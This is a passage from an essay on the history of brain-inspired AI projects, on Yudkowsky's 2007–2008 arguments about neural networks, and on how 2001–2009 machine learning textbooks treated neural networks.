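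Each cell makes its predictions through branches that receive signals from other cells. When more than 15 connections on one branch are active together, the cell enters a predictive state without firing. If its column becomes active at the next step, the cell fires first and silences its neighbours. Because the prediction was correct, HTM strengthens the branch's connections from cells that had just been active and weakens its other connections. Each increase is 0.1, so a new connection, which starts at a strength of 0.21, needs three increases to pass 0.5 and take effect.

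This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which connections grow stronger between cells that are active in close succession. Unlike backpropagation, it uses only information available at the connection itself. Cui and colleagues state that they did not derive the rule from gradient descent, the stepwise reduction of error that backpropagation makes possible.

They compared HTM with long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network with internal memory, trained by backpropagation. Both learned a set of artificial sequences perfectly, though HTM saw each item only once. Without any tuning, HTM predicted demand for New York taxis two and a half hours ahead about as well as LSTM, and it adapted faster when the researchers altered the traffic pattern. On a small artificial grammar, HTM was slightly less accurate, at 98.4 per cent against LSTM's 100. Replacing one item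 in a sequence with a random symbol also easily disrupted HTM's predictions.

These results are respectable, but the LSTM had only 20 memory cells, and HTM had 65,536 cells of its own. Google was already using far larger LSTMs for speech recognition, while Cui and colleagues had not yet tried HTM on speech or video. HTM still has a few followers, and *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025) proposes special hardware to speed it up.

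### The Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins later came to think that each cortical column, a small patch of neocortex, learns complete models of objects as the eye or finger moves over them. The white paper *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) predicts that this principle will be "the foundation for a new type of AI". In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested Monty, the first program built on the principle, on 77 simulated household objects.

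Monty senses only a small patch of an object at a time. While learning, it moves over the surface and stores points, each with a location, a surface orientation and features such as colour. To recognise an object, it keeps many hypotheses about which object it is sensing, how the object is turned and where the patch lies on it. Each movement shifts the supposed locations, and each observation raises or lowers the score of every hypothesis. If the two best candidates are a mug and a soup can, Monty moves to where the mug's handle should be.

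Monty identified 98.6 per cent of the objects in familiar positions and 93.0 per cent in new ones. In a separate test, after a single view of each object, it was right about half the time, compared with about 30 per cent for a vision transformer (a modern image network) trained from scratch. A transformer already trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty. But when the objects were introduced one at a time, even that transformer forgot earlier ones as it learned new ones, while Monty forgot very little.

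Forgetting is a weakness of gradient training, and Monty avoids it because storing a new point doesn't change the old ones. But the test was easy in other ways. Each object appeared alone, the simulator supplied exact distances, and Monty was given each object's identity and orientation during training. Leadholm and colleagues call Monty "nascent", and it is still research software. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026), a review of the first quarter, lists 197 changes to Monty's code and a working prototype that connects Monty to another simulator.

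Numenta has moved toward deep learning. In 2023 it was selling software for running large language models on ordinary processors, under the name NuPIC, which it had previously used for its HTM code. In January 2025 Numenta made the Thousand Brains Project an independent non-profit with seven full-time employees, and said the company would apply its own technology to deep learning.

### Vicarious

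George left Numenta and founded Vicarious with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix around 2010. According to Vicarious' *Attempting to Code the Human Brain* (2020), the founders planned to start with the senses, especially vision, because of its importance in early childhood. IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company* reported that the company raised $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

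Vicarious's best-known result was reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. It announced the result in 2013, and George and colleagues published the method in *Science* in 2017. Their recursive cortical network builds a letter's outline from a hierarchy of smaller contour pieces, with links between neighbouring pieces to keep the outline continuous. It recognises letters by passing information up and down the hierarchy to find the combination of outlines that best fits the image. Despite its name, the network is a graphical model, and Vicarious did not train it by backpropagation.

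The model solved 66.6 per cent of one common type of CAPTCHA after seeing only a few examples of each character. A convolutional network did better, at 89.9 per cent, but needed about 2.3 million training images. When George's team moved the letters 15 per cent further apart, which makes them easier for people to read, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 38.4 per cent. These results were good evidence that a model with built-in knowledge of shape can learn from much less data. Vicarious never showed that the approach worked on photographs in general, and turned to industrial robots.

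In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced it was buying the business. George and a smaller team went to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, found the split strange for a business that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. George has since returned to brain-inspired AI. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, announced that George would lead AI research at Astera, which has committed more than $1 billion to the work over the coming decade.

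### Simulated tissue and brain-like chips

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, wanted much more biological detail than Hawkins or George. He started the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 to rebuild a piece of rat neocortex in a supercomputer. The simulation divided each neuron into many short segments and solved equations for the voltage and the flow of ions in each one. Markram believed that a simulation built from enough measurements would behave like real tissue and show how the brain works. In a 2009 talk in Oxford, he said a human brain could be built this way within ten years.

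In 2015 his team published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat brain, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses connecting them. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, almost three million times as many, and no one had simulated one by the end of 2019.

Markram also led a much larger project, the Human Brain Project, which the European Union selected in 2013 for ten years of funding, with a planned budget of over €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. Markram lost his leadership role in 2015, and the project turned to brain atlases, databases and shared computing. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, though its research platform, EBRAINS, continues. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and a new non-profit, the Open Brain Institute, took over its models.

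Markram's missed forecast suggests that he underestimated the difficulty, but it is weak evidence about whether neural networks could lead to AI. His simulated neurons had no task to learn, so their performance could not be compared with an SVM's.

In 2008 DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began its SyNAPSE programme to build electronics that would match a mammal's brain in function, size and power consumption. In 2009 IBM's team, under Dharmendra Modha, announced a simulation with more than a billion neurons, about as many as a cat's cortex has. Markram agreed with Modha that AI should imitate the brain, but he denounced the announcement as a publicity stunt because the simulation treated each neuron as a simple point.

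IBM's TrueNorth chip followed in 2014. It had a million artificial neurons and 256 million connections, and used about 70 milliwatts, far less than an ordinary processor. Its neurons sent signals only when needed, as brief pulses called spikes. LeCun objected that networks of spiking neurons had never come close to the best results on any task of interest, such as recognising objects in photographs.

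IBM's team then largely adopted LeCun's methods. In 2016 they trained convolutional networks with a version of backpropagation, transferred the weights to TrueNorth and came close to the best published accuracy on several image and speech tasks. TrueNorth's successor, NorthPole (2023), dropped spikes. It keeps memory next to the circuits that calculate, as the brain does, and IBM reported that it classified images with about 25 times the energy efficiency of a comparable graphics chip. In late 2025 IBM described a prototype in which 288 NorthPole cards ran language models with eight billion weights.

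### A model of the visual cortex

Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his student Thomas Serre had the strongest test results before 2010 of anyone trying to copy the brain. They wanted to reproduce what the visual cortex does in the first fraction of a second after an image appears, before feedback has much time to act. Poggio had begun their model with Maximilian Riesenhuber in the 1990s. Its alternating layers imitate two types of cell that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in cats.

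"Simple" cells detect edges at particular angles and positions. Each "complex" cell outputs the strongest response among several simple cells of the same kind at neighbouring positions and sizes. If an edge that produces a response of 0.9 moves two pixels, a different simple cell responds with 0.9, but the complex cell's output stays the same. The next layer compares the result with patches stored from natural photographs, and another layer again takes the strongest responses. The final numbers go to an ordinary classifier such as an SVM.

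In 2007, Serre, Aude Oliva and Poggio showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each, followed by a pattern that interrupted further processing. People correctly judged whether a photograph contained an animal 80 per cent of the time, and the model was correct 82 per cent of the time. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, an early version of the model got 42 per cent right with 30 training examples per category, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. This was a good result in 2005, but within a year SVMs with kernels designed for images reached about 65 per cent.

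The design is very similar to LeCun's convolutional network. The main difference is that LeCun trained all the filters by backpropagation, while Serre fixed the first ones by hand and copied the others from photographs. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus trained a convolutional network on Caltech-101 with 30 examples per category, and it got 46.5 per cent right. It got 86.5 per cent when most of its filters came from earlier training on more than a million ImageNet photographs. Gradient training was far better than copying biology once it had enough data, but with the data available in 2005 it might have looked no better.

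Gradient-trained networks also became better models of biology. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that a network optimised to recognise objects predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex better than Poggio and Serre's model did. But in 2025 Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Serre argued that as networks have become still more accurate, they have become worse models of the visual system. Poggio now works largely on the theory of deep learning.

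### Fidelity, gradients and test results

| Project | What it copied | How it learned | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTM | Columns, branches of neurons | Hebbian rule | Level with a small LSTM on taxi demand |
| Monty | Movement, the role of a column | Storing points | 98.6% on 77 simulated objects |
| Vicarious | Contours, feedback | Building outlines from a few examples | 66.6% on a common CAPTCHA |
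| Blue Brain | Cell shapes, ion flows | No task to learn | None in AI |
| TrueNorth | Spikes, low power use | Backpropagation, from 2016 | Near the best on several tasks |
| Poggio and Serre | Simple and complex cells | Stored patches, then a classifier | 42% on Caltech-101 |

More biological detail did not bring better results. The most detailed simulation had no results to compare, and TrueNorth became competitive only after IBM stopped trying to make its learning resemble the brain's. Even Hawkins's group has moved from HTM, which modelled the branches of individual neurons, to Monty, which uses coordinates and scores instead of neurons.

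Money explains part of the difference. Seven employees cannot do what Google's thousands of engineers do, so Monty has not been fairly tested on large problems. But Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project had far more money than the academic groups that developed deep learning before 2012. Those groups had a training method that reliably lowered error when they used more data and faster computers. None of the projects that tried to copy the brain found a biological learning rule that did this.

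Successful researchers still borrowed from neuroscience. The Register (2014) quoted Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, as saying his team could take inspiration from biology "but are not slavish to it". Hawkins replied that he was disappointed that so few people thought they needed to understand the brain.

### Was the brain good evidence for neural networks?

Many supporters have argued that neural networks will work because the brain is one. One reading of the record is that these supporters were right. The brain was proof that a very large number of slow, simple units with adjustable connections can see, talk and do mathematics. No such proof existed for kernel machines. The brain's example also gave researchers a reason to persist when the theory was discouraging and the test results were mixed, as they were in 2005. Some specific ideas taken from the brain were useful too, including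 the use of several layers and the repeated filters in convolutional networks. Hawkins's emphasis on prediction looks better now than it did in 2004, since language models learn mostly by predicting the next token.

The other reading is that resemblance to the brain contributed very little to success. HTM, Blue Brain and LeCun's networks were all inspired by the brain in some way, so that inspiration could not show which of them would succeed. Backpropagation made the difference, and there is no good evidence that the brain uses it in anything like its standard form. The transformer, the design behind current language models, came from work on machine translation rather than anatomy. Yudkowsky also objected to arguing from resemblance, and the failure of the most faithful copies supports him on this point.

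Both readings of the argument are partly right. The brain is strong evidence that some network can be intelligent, but weak evidence that a particular network, trained by a particular method, will become intelligent by a given date. In 2005 it was a good reason not to dismiss neural networks as a family, though investing in any one of them still called for test results.

Hawkins also claimed that nobody could build intelligent machines before understanding the neocortex. This turned out to be wrong. Machines now hold conversations and prove theorems, though neuroscientists still have no agreed theory of how the cortex works.

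A closer copy of the brain might still be more efficient. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, and doesn't forget old objects when learning new ones. Astera's *Neuro-AI* accepts that models will keep improving with more data and computing power, but justifies its research on the grounds that they are inefficient compared with the brain.

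## What early rationalists wrote about neural networks

Yudkowsky mostly wrote about neural networks in passing. His remarks are scattered over a mailing-list message from 1998, a book chapter from 2002 and at least eight posts on Overcoming Bias from 2007 and 2008. Many of these posts are about some wider mistake in reasoning, with neural networks as the example. Four claims keep coming back:

- Promoters sold neural networks as a revolt against logic.
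- Resemblance to the brain is no evidence that a design will work.
- Three decades of neural networks had not produced general intelligence.
- People will have to understand intelligence before they can build it.

### Two early statements

In 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier, a member of the Extropians mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, wrote that neural networks were very simple yet effective at some tasks, and that it was easy to predict that memory, analogy and imagination would emerge in them. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 14 September, in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, that symbolic AI and connectionism (the neural network approach) were both "flat wrong". He wrote that programmers would have to code thought by hand, "with LOTS OF HARD WORK". His model for this was Copycat, a program from Douglas Hofstadter's research group that solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd,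 what does ijk change to?" Copycat looks for bonds between neighbouring letters and for groups of letters. This breaks the search for an analogy into small operations that a programmer can specify.

Four years later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a fuller reason. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way a few equations explain motion. He thought intelligence came from many specialised parts working together. He argued that knowing that neurons produce human intelligence doesn't explain it, just as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them.

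Yudkowsky called neural networks "generically" but not "generally" intelligent. He meant that people could train one on any problem where small changes led to improvement steadily enough for the available computing power, but that it remained a stand-alone tool. Taken literally, this condition means that neural networks can solve more problems as computers get faster, and he gave no argument about where this would stop. He thought such tools might support the early stages of a general AI. He was harsher about semantic networks, the diagrams of linked concepts used in symbolic AI, which he considered "poisonous to AI research".

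The chapter appeared in print only in 2007. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalled that when he wrote the chapter he believed he had rejected human-like AI, but was "still looking to the human brain for inspiration". He objected to people who copied one visible feature of the brain and expected intelligence to follow, but not to studying the brain.

### A revolt against logic

In a post about originality on 12 October 2007, Yudkowsky wrote that everyone outside AI gave the same ready-made answer, neural networks, when asked for a revolutionary idea in the field. He complained that people who try to think outside the box all run to the same spot outside it. He compared neural networks to "aging hippies" because their supporters had been presenting them as a rebellion since the 1970s.

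On 17 November 2008, he wrote that when he told people he worked in AI, they often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists), in the tone of "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?" He thought promoters of neural networks had taken a piece of calculus, left out the mathematics and presented it as the side of freedom in a war between chaos and order. The next day, in *Failure By Affective Analogy*, he wrote that they described the bad side as centralized, serial and rigid, and the good side as distributed, parallel and flexible. He argued that enough pleasant words can make a method seem capable of general intelligence even when nobody can describe the steps from one to the other.

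He named the underlying error the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, after an imaginary alchemist who coats lead with lemon glazing because gold is yellow too. Every failure of one kind of AI seems to support the other if there are only two kinds, but it is very little evidence about any particular alternative if there are hundreds.

Several of Yudkowsky's examples belonged to neither side. Bayesian networks are parallel and distributed, yet they follow from the axioms of probability. At the first seminar of Redwood Neuroscience, the institute Hawkins founded, Yudkowsky saw a video of a legged robot that learned to run in about a minute. Roughly twenty simulated neurons controlled it, each with its own name and equation, and its builders had modelled them on detailed studies of biology. Yudkowsky was very impressed, and stressed that the builders "knew how that network worked".

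He had also met someone who considered Google's Arabic translator a triumph for the side of chaos, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic. Yudkowsky answered that Deep Blue's programmers had played poor chess too, and that the translator probably used well-understood Bayesian methods. Peter Norvig of Google told him that the team had started with a Bayesian calculation and then moved a couple of steps away from it. (Google switched its translator to neural networks in 2016.)

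One commenter replied that the division between the two camps had been real. In the 1980s, researchers in symbolic AI did not use continuous mathematics and did not want to see it in their papers. To many people, "neural networks" simply meant computing with continuous quantities. The commenter suggested that this culture helped to explain why backpropagation took so long to arrive. This is a good argument, because backpropagation needs smooth functions, and a field that avoided calculus was unlikely to find it.

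Yudkowsky's description of the sales talk fits the press conference of 1958 and the boom of the late 1980s quite well, but it fits the research of 2008 badly, because by then few machine learning researchers were choosing between neural networks and logic. A commenter named Jed made this objection that December, writing that researchers "grew out of" most of this long ago. He explained that neural networks had for a while been a label for statistical learning, until serious researchers began to study it directly. Yudkowsky agreed that much of AI had moved on. He was criticizing the people who openly set out to build general intelligence, many of whom, he thought, still believed in mysterious algorithms.

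### What Yudkowsky granted

The post of 17 November 2008 also contains his most favourable remarks about neural networks. He explained backpropagation correctly, called it "ridiculously simple" in retrospect, and wrote that it worked well in practice on a wide class of problems. He thought it involved much deeper mathematics than a logic program that deduces that Socrates is mortal, and called the difference "Newton versus Aristotle".

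He even called neural networks easier to analyse than such programs. He reasoned that a network does its work inside the computer, where a researcher can look at it, while most of the work in a logic program happens in the head of the person who decides to type "Human(Socrates)". This view is in tension with his paper on global risk from the same year, where he objected to neural networks because users cannot tell how they reach their decisions.

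Yudkowsky expected that traditional symbolic AI would never yield general intelligence, even on a computer "the size of the moon". He made no equally definite prediction about neural networks in these posts. He expressed his doubts about them in jokes and rhetorical questions, so it is harder to tell exactly what he was ruling out.

He also liked gradient descent when it was combined with probability theory. In *Selling Nonapples*, posted on 13 November 2008, he compared two styles of robotics. Rodney Brooks built robots from many small reflexes, with no central model of the world. Sebastian Thrun, whose team had won a 212-kilometre race for driverless cars in 2005, used probabilities to combine uncertain measurements from many sensors.

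Thrun had also written a programming language, CES, in which a programmer could leave gaps in the code for the computer to fill from training examples by gradient descent. He used it to write the program for a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines and train it in under two hours. CES also shortened another program from 5,000 lines to 52. Neural networks learn from examples by gradient descent too, so Yudkowsky was not objecting to that way of learning. He credited the gain to the structure that CES imposed. He complained that Brooks had thrown out central planning without putting anything definite in its place, and called such designs "just protests".

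A commenter called Shane objected that a robotics researcher had told him all the top robot soccer teams had used Brooks's approach because it worked well and was simple to program. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't match what he had heard, and that he would treat his own information as unstable until he had more evidence.

His best-known remark about neural networks came in a reply to someone more hostile to them than he was. Under the post of 17 November, a commenter using the name Marvin Minsky accused him of repeating misinformation about *Perceptrons*. The commenter wrote that even a network with many layers could not tell whether an image contained one object or several, unless it had about as many layers as the image had points, but admitted to having no decent proof.

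The number of layers is wrong. A network can first compute which lit points touch, then which are joined by a path of up to two steps, then four, then eight. On a grid of 400 points, like that of the Mark I perceptron, nine doublings cover every possible path. Each doubling takes two layers, so about 20 layers are enough, although a network built this way would need hundreds of millions of units. This doesn't show whether backpropagation would find the right weights.

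Yudkowsky answered that he had never called the book invalid, and that he wasn't surprised if nobody had trained a network to do this in general. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts." He was telling a critic of neural networks that he wasn't defending them, but his reference to other posts suggests he wasn't just being polite.

### Resemblance to the brain

Yudkowsky's longest-running argument about neural networks was against the analogy with the brain. In 2002 he wrote that early promoters, who advertised "the same parallel architecture as the human brain", should at most have claimed the architecture of an earthworm's brain. He thought even that would have been wrong, because real neurons are much more complicated. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, posted on 22 June 2008, he called the analogy "science by voodoo doll" and compared it to building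 a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk.

*Failure By Analogy*, from 18 November 2008, contains the most complete version of the argument. Inventors once built flying machines that flapped their wings because birds do, and the machines didn't fly. The Wright brothers also looked at birds, but they calculated the lift of their wings, and the calculation didn't depend on any facts about birds. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to explain in the same way how their AI would produce intelligence, without pointing to a human being.

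He offered another explanation of why brains work. Evolution had improved their design over a very long time, and it used neurons because nothing else was available. If so, a brain's abilities come from that long selection, and a network that copies only "the spiderwebby look" has copied the wrong part. He applied the same test to people who estimated the brain's computing power and planned to buy a computer to match. He asked what reason they had, without the example of the brain, to think that large amounts of computing power had anything to do with intelligence.

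Hanson, unpersuaded, asked whether Yudkowsky was "just saying 'prefer better analogies'". He thought anyone trying to learn about one thing from similar things would be foolish not to look for analogies, but also foolish to expect too much of them. Another commenter, derekz, called analogies "great guess generators" but said the guesses need separate checking. LeCun similarly used the brain as a source of ideas to test.

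The earthworm is also weaker evidence against neural networks than it seems. Worms and people have broadly similar neurons, so much of the difference in their intelligence must come from how many neurons they have and how those neurons are connected. Yudkowsky credited natural selection for the connections. But training also improves a network's connections through a great many small corrections, and he did not explain why evolution's corrections could produce intelligence but backpropagation's could not.

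Some readers of *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* doubted that anyone held the view it attacked. One didn't think anybody in AI or brain research had ever expected a network to be intelligent in the broad sense. Another, Jeff, called the argument a "strawman" and defended people who used simulated neurons as building blocks or, like the Blue Brain team, checked their simulations against real tissue.

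Yudkowsky answered with the example of Artificial Development, a company that had raised millions of dollars for a brain-like AI whose publicity he found unrealistic. He added that such thinking had been popular in the 1980s. He had "nothing but respect" for researchers who knew the limits of gradient descent. Jeff accepted this. Yudkowsky's answer narrows his criticism a great deal, and it leaves open whether he thought these researchers could ever reach general intelligence by improving their networks.

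### Thirty years without general intelligence

In his October 2007 post on originality, Yudkowsky wrote that enthusiasm for neural networks had been around for three decades and added, "Still no general intelligence." This reads naturally as a reason to expect little from them. One commenter read it that way and objected that neural networks were already useful in many fields, so the lack of a general AI was "no condemnation".

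A year later Yudkowsky himself rejected the inference. He wrote that neural networks had been "failing" for thirty years, and explained that he meant "not yet succeeding". He did not think this alone supported any conclusion, and only asked people to stop calling neural networks the new revolutionary idea. Treating their record as evidence against them would have been inconsistent, because he had just argued that a thousand failed logic programs were not even suggestive evidence against symbolic AI.

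Yudkowsky's own history of backpropagation also weakens the argument from failure. He dated backpropagation to 1974, 17 years after Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron. Without knowing the history, he would have guessed that the step would take between five minutes and three days. He concluded that even simple mathematical ideas can take many years, and that work on making AI safe should therefore start early. But if an easy step took 17 years, it is not surprising that general intelligence had not arrived after 30.

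Three decades is a high estimate. Backpropagation became widely known only in 1986, 21 years before the first of these posts, and for about half of that time most machine learning researchers were working on other methods.

### Understanding before building

Yudkowsky's remaining claim was the most important to him, and it applied to far more than neural networks. In *Artificial Addition*, from November 2007, he imagined a world where people can add but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators look up answers in a huge table of sums that experts typed in. Everyone has a plan for a better calculator, but nobody sets out to discover what addition is. Some want to add more facts, while others want to evolve a calculator or wait for a computer as powerful as the brain. One recommends neural networks, because "you can train them to do things without knowing how they do them".

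Yudkowsky's example of a real discovery was Judea Pearl's work on graphical models. Logicians had struggled with the commonsense reasoning that a burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglary unlikely again. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes each happen on one day in 1,000, independently, and the alarm always responds to both and to nothing else. When it rings, the probability of a burglary is about 50 per cent. If there has been an earthquake, the alarm would have rung anyway, so the probability falls back to 0.1 per cent. Ordinary logic handles this badly because a new fact can never cancel a valid conclusion, whereas Pearl's method handles it directly. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence would require more insights of this kind.

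In 2002 he had blamed the field's failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence, but by 2007 he put far more weight on basic mathematical insights. He still had a low opinion of neural networks. He had earlier thought they were too simple to be a mind, and now he thought people used them to avoid learning what a mind is.

Yudkowsky put the later view most bluntly in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, posted on 7 December 2008. It opens with a man asking Yudkowsky whether he is using neural networks. He replies, "I think emphatically not." The man finds it wonderful that neural networks solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky tells him that ignorance about a network cannot be what makes it work. He also objects, on safety grounds, that nobody could predict a good outcome from an AI built that way.

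He then listed five proposals for building AI without understanding it:

1. Buy a computer that matches the brain's speed and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Type in an enormous number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Evolve an AI with a huge amount of computing power.

He granted that scanning and evolution would eventually work, given enough time and resources. He did not say the same of neural networks on a brain-sized computer, the proposal closest to what AI companies later did. This omission is hard to justify by his own standard, because evolving a mind requires no more understanding of it than training one does.

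Commenters questioned whether the missing insight existed. One expected insight to play only a small part, along with a lot of "parameter tweaking that we don't understand". Another thought that a researcher would have the insight only after 10,000 failed programs. When LessWrong reposted the essay some years later as *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a commenter objected that machine learning "routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand, but work". This is the strongest objection, because it was already true in 2008. The digit reader from Bell Labs had been processing cheques for over a decade, though nobody could say what most of its weights meant.

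### Hanson's different doubt

Hanson was sceptical too, but for nearly the opposite reason. In his reply to *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he warned that some systems are "a mass of details" with no powerful insight to find. A day earlier, in *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) had called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture would create human-level intelligence. He thought an AI, like a cell or an economy, would need a vast amount of content, built up and shared by many people. He had some sympathy for Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since the 1980s.

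Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby doesn't get raw data. Hanson answered that babies also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct their attention to useful ones. Yudkowsky said he pictured an AI developing in much the same way, but with less built in at the start. On this question he was closer to Bengio and LeCun than Hanson was, since he expected an AI to learn most of what it knew. But he wanted the programmer to first build in methods such as updating on evidence and reasoning about causes, whereas Bengio and LeCun hoped that a network could learn most of its own internal machinery.

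### No mention of deep networks

None of these posts discusses the deep-network results of 2006 to 2008. Yudkowsky did not mention layer-wise pretraining, convolutional networks, or the work of Hinton, LeCun or Bengio. In November 2008 he wrote that networks trained by backpropagation "usually had a grand total of 3 layers", which means one hidden layer between input and output. That was accurate for most networks people had built, but Hinton's group had published a method for training deeper ones two years earlier.

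Yudkowsky had a good opportunity to hear of this work. Jed, the commenter who told him that the field had moved on, recommended the papers from the last couple of NIPS conferences and joked that the word "Neural" in the conference's name was "just a fossil". The Montreal group had presented its experiments on layer-wise training at NIPS in December 2006. In his reply, Yudkowsky discussed Thrun and praised a textbook, but didn't mention the papers. The posts contain no judgment of the new results, favorable or unfavorable.

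Jed thought that support vector machines (SVMs) had been the fashion "a few years ago" and wasn't sure what had replaced them. A LessWrong commenter still called them the current fashion, and recalled that neural networks had usually won comparisons in the late 1980s, when they were popular, and that genetic algorithms had usually won in the early 1990s. According to the commenter, SVMs now usually won, and neural networks no longer beat older methods. The commenter was writing from memory, and nobody in the thread supplied any papers documenting the pattern when another user asked for them. The pattern could plausibly arise because researchers put more effort into the method they favour. Caruana and his colleagues, for instance, tuned the SVMs far more than the neural networks in their 2008 comparison.

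## What machine learning textbooks said from 2001 to 2009

The commenters who argued in 2008 about the standing of neural networks in the field relied mostly on memory. An outsider could get a more considered answer from a textbook. Neural networks had their own chapter in both *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001, second edition 2009), by the Stanford statisticians Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, and Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006).

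Richard Duda, Peter Hart and David Stork's *Pattern Classification* (2001) was a standard text for engineers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003 and 2009) was the usual introduction to AI as a whole. David MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) combined machine learning with the theory of communication. Bernhard Schölkopf and Alexander Smola's *Learning with Kernels* (2002) and Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009) each covered a single family of methods.

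| Book | Pages on neural networks | Method the authors favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Duda, Hart and Stork (2001) | About 70 of 650 | None in general |
| Schölkopf and Smola (2002) | No chapter | SVMs and other kernel methods |
| MacKay (2003) | About 70 of 630 | Bayesian methods, including Bayesian neural networks |
| Russell and Norvig (2003) | About 13 of 1,080 | None in general |
| Bishop (2006) | 66 of 738 | Bayesian methods and graphical models |
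| Hastie and colleagues (2009) | 28 of about 745 | Boosted trees |
| Russell and Norvig (2009) | About 11 of 1,130 | SVMs, as the first thing to try |
| Koller and Friedman (2009) | No chapter | Graphical models |

### Nine ratings

Hastie and colleagues rated several kinds of method as good, fair or poor on nine points. The methods included neural networks, SVMs, decision trees, MARS (which fits data with lines that bend at chosen points) and methods that judge a new example by the most similar old ones. Neural networks and SVMs share a column here because their ratings were identical.

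| | Neural networks and SVMs | Trees | MARS | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing numbers and categories | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Missing values | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Resisting extreme input values | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Unaffected by rescaling inputs | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Coping with many examples | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
| Ignoring irrelevant inputs | Poor | Good | Good | Poor |
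| Combining inputs into weighted sums | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Interpretability | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Predictive power | Good | Poor | Fair | Good |

In these ratings, neural networks and SVMs both predicted well, and both were awkward to use for data mining, so the ratings don't show that SVMs had made neural networks obsolete. By data mining, Hastie and colleagues meant the search for patterns in large commercial and industrial records, where values are missing, many measurements are irrelevant and the client wants an explanation. They thought neural networks could be quite useful for pure prediction, as in pattern recognition, but "far less useful for data mining".

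The ratings were expert judgments, given without test scores. Jerome Friedman had helped to invent a leading kind of decision tree, as well as MARS and gradient boosting, so he was partly rating his own methods. But he and his co-authors rated single trees poor on predictive power, which suggests they were trying to be fair. The second edition's preface lists the changes to each chapter without mentioning the ratings, so they probably date from 2001.

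Hastie and colleagues rated neural networks poor at coping with large numbers of examples, which looks wrong even by the standards of their own book. In their neural network chapter, they wrote that training time is proportional to the product of the numbers of examples, inputs, hidden units and passes through the data. They also noted that a network can update its weights after each example, which lets it handle very large training sets. The rating was fairer for SVMs with kernels. A reader who trusted it for neural networks would have overlooked their ability to learn from large datasets, the advantage that mattered most after 2012.

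### The case for boosted trees

For data mining, Hastie and colleagues instead recommended combining many small decision trees by boosting. Their chapter *Boosting and Additive Trees* explains the original algorithm, AdaBoost. Suppose there are ten training examples, each with a weight of 1, and the first tree misclassifies two of them. Its error rate is 0.2, so AdaBoost multiplies the weights of those two examples by 0.8/0.2 = 4. They now weigh 8 in total, as much as the eight examples the tree classified correctly. A second tree that made the same predictions would have a weighted error of 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so the second tree has to classify the examples differently. In the final vote, each tree counts in proportion to the logarithm of its factor, so more accurate trees have more influence.

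The chapter tests this on artificial data with ten measurements per example, where the label depends on whether the sum of their squares exceeds a threshold. A "stump", a tree that splits the data once using one measurement, misclassified 45.8 per cent of new examples. A large tree misclassified 24.7 per cent, and 400 boosted stumps 5.8 per cent. The problem suits stumps unusually well, because each measurement contributes separately to the sum. But boosting also did well on real data, and in 1996 Leo Breiman, a statistician who had worked on trees with Friedman, called boosted trees the "best off-the-shelf classifier in the world".

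A user can apply an "off-the-shelf" method without much data preparation or careful tuning. Hastie and colleagues found that neural networks did not meet this standard. SVMs did not meet it either, since Hsu and colleagues' procedure for using them consisted mostly of preparing data and tuning.

### How Hastie and colleagues treated neural networks

Hastie and colleagues began their neural network chapter by complaining that "a great deal of hype" had made neural networks seem magical and mysterious, and wrote that they are just nonlinear statistical models. The chapter compares neural networks with projection pursuit regression, which Friedman and Werner Stuetzle published in 1981. Both methods form weighted sums of the inputs, apply a nonlinear function to each sum and add up the results. Projection pursuit estimates each function from the data, while a neural network uses the same S-shaped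 function for every sum, so it needs more units.

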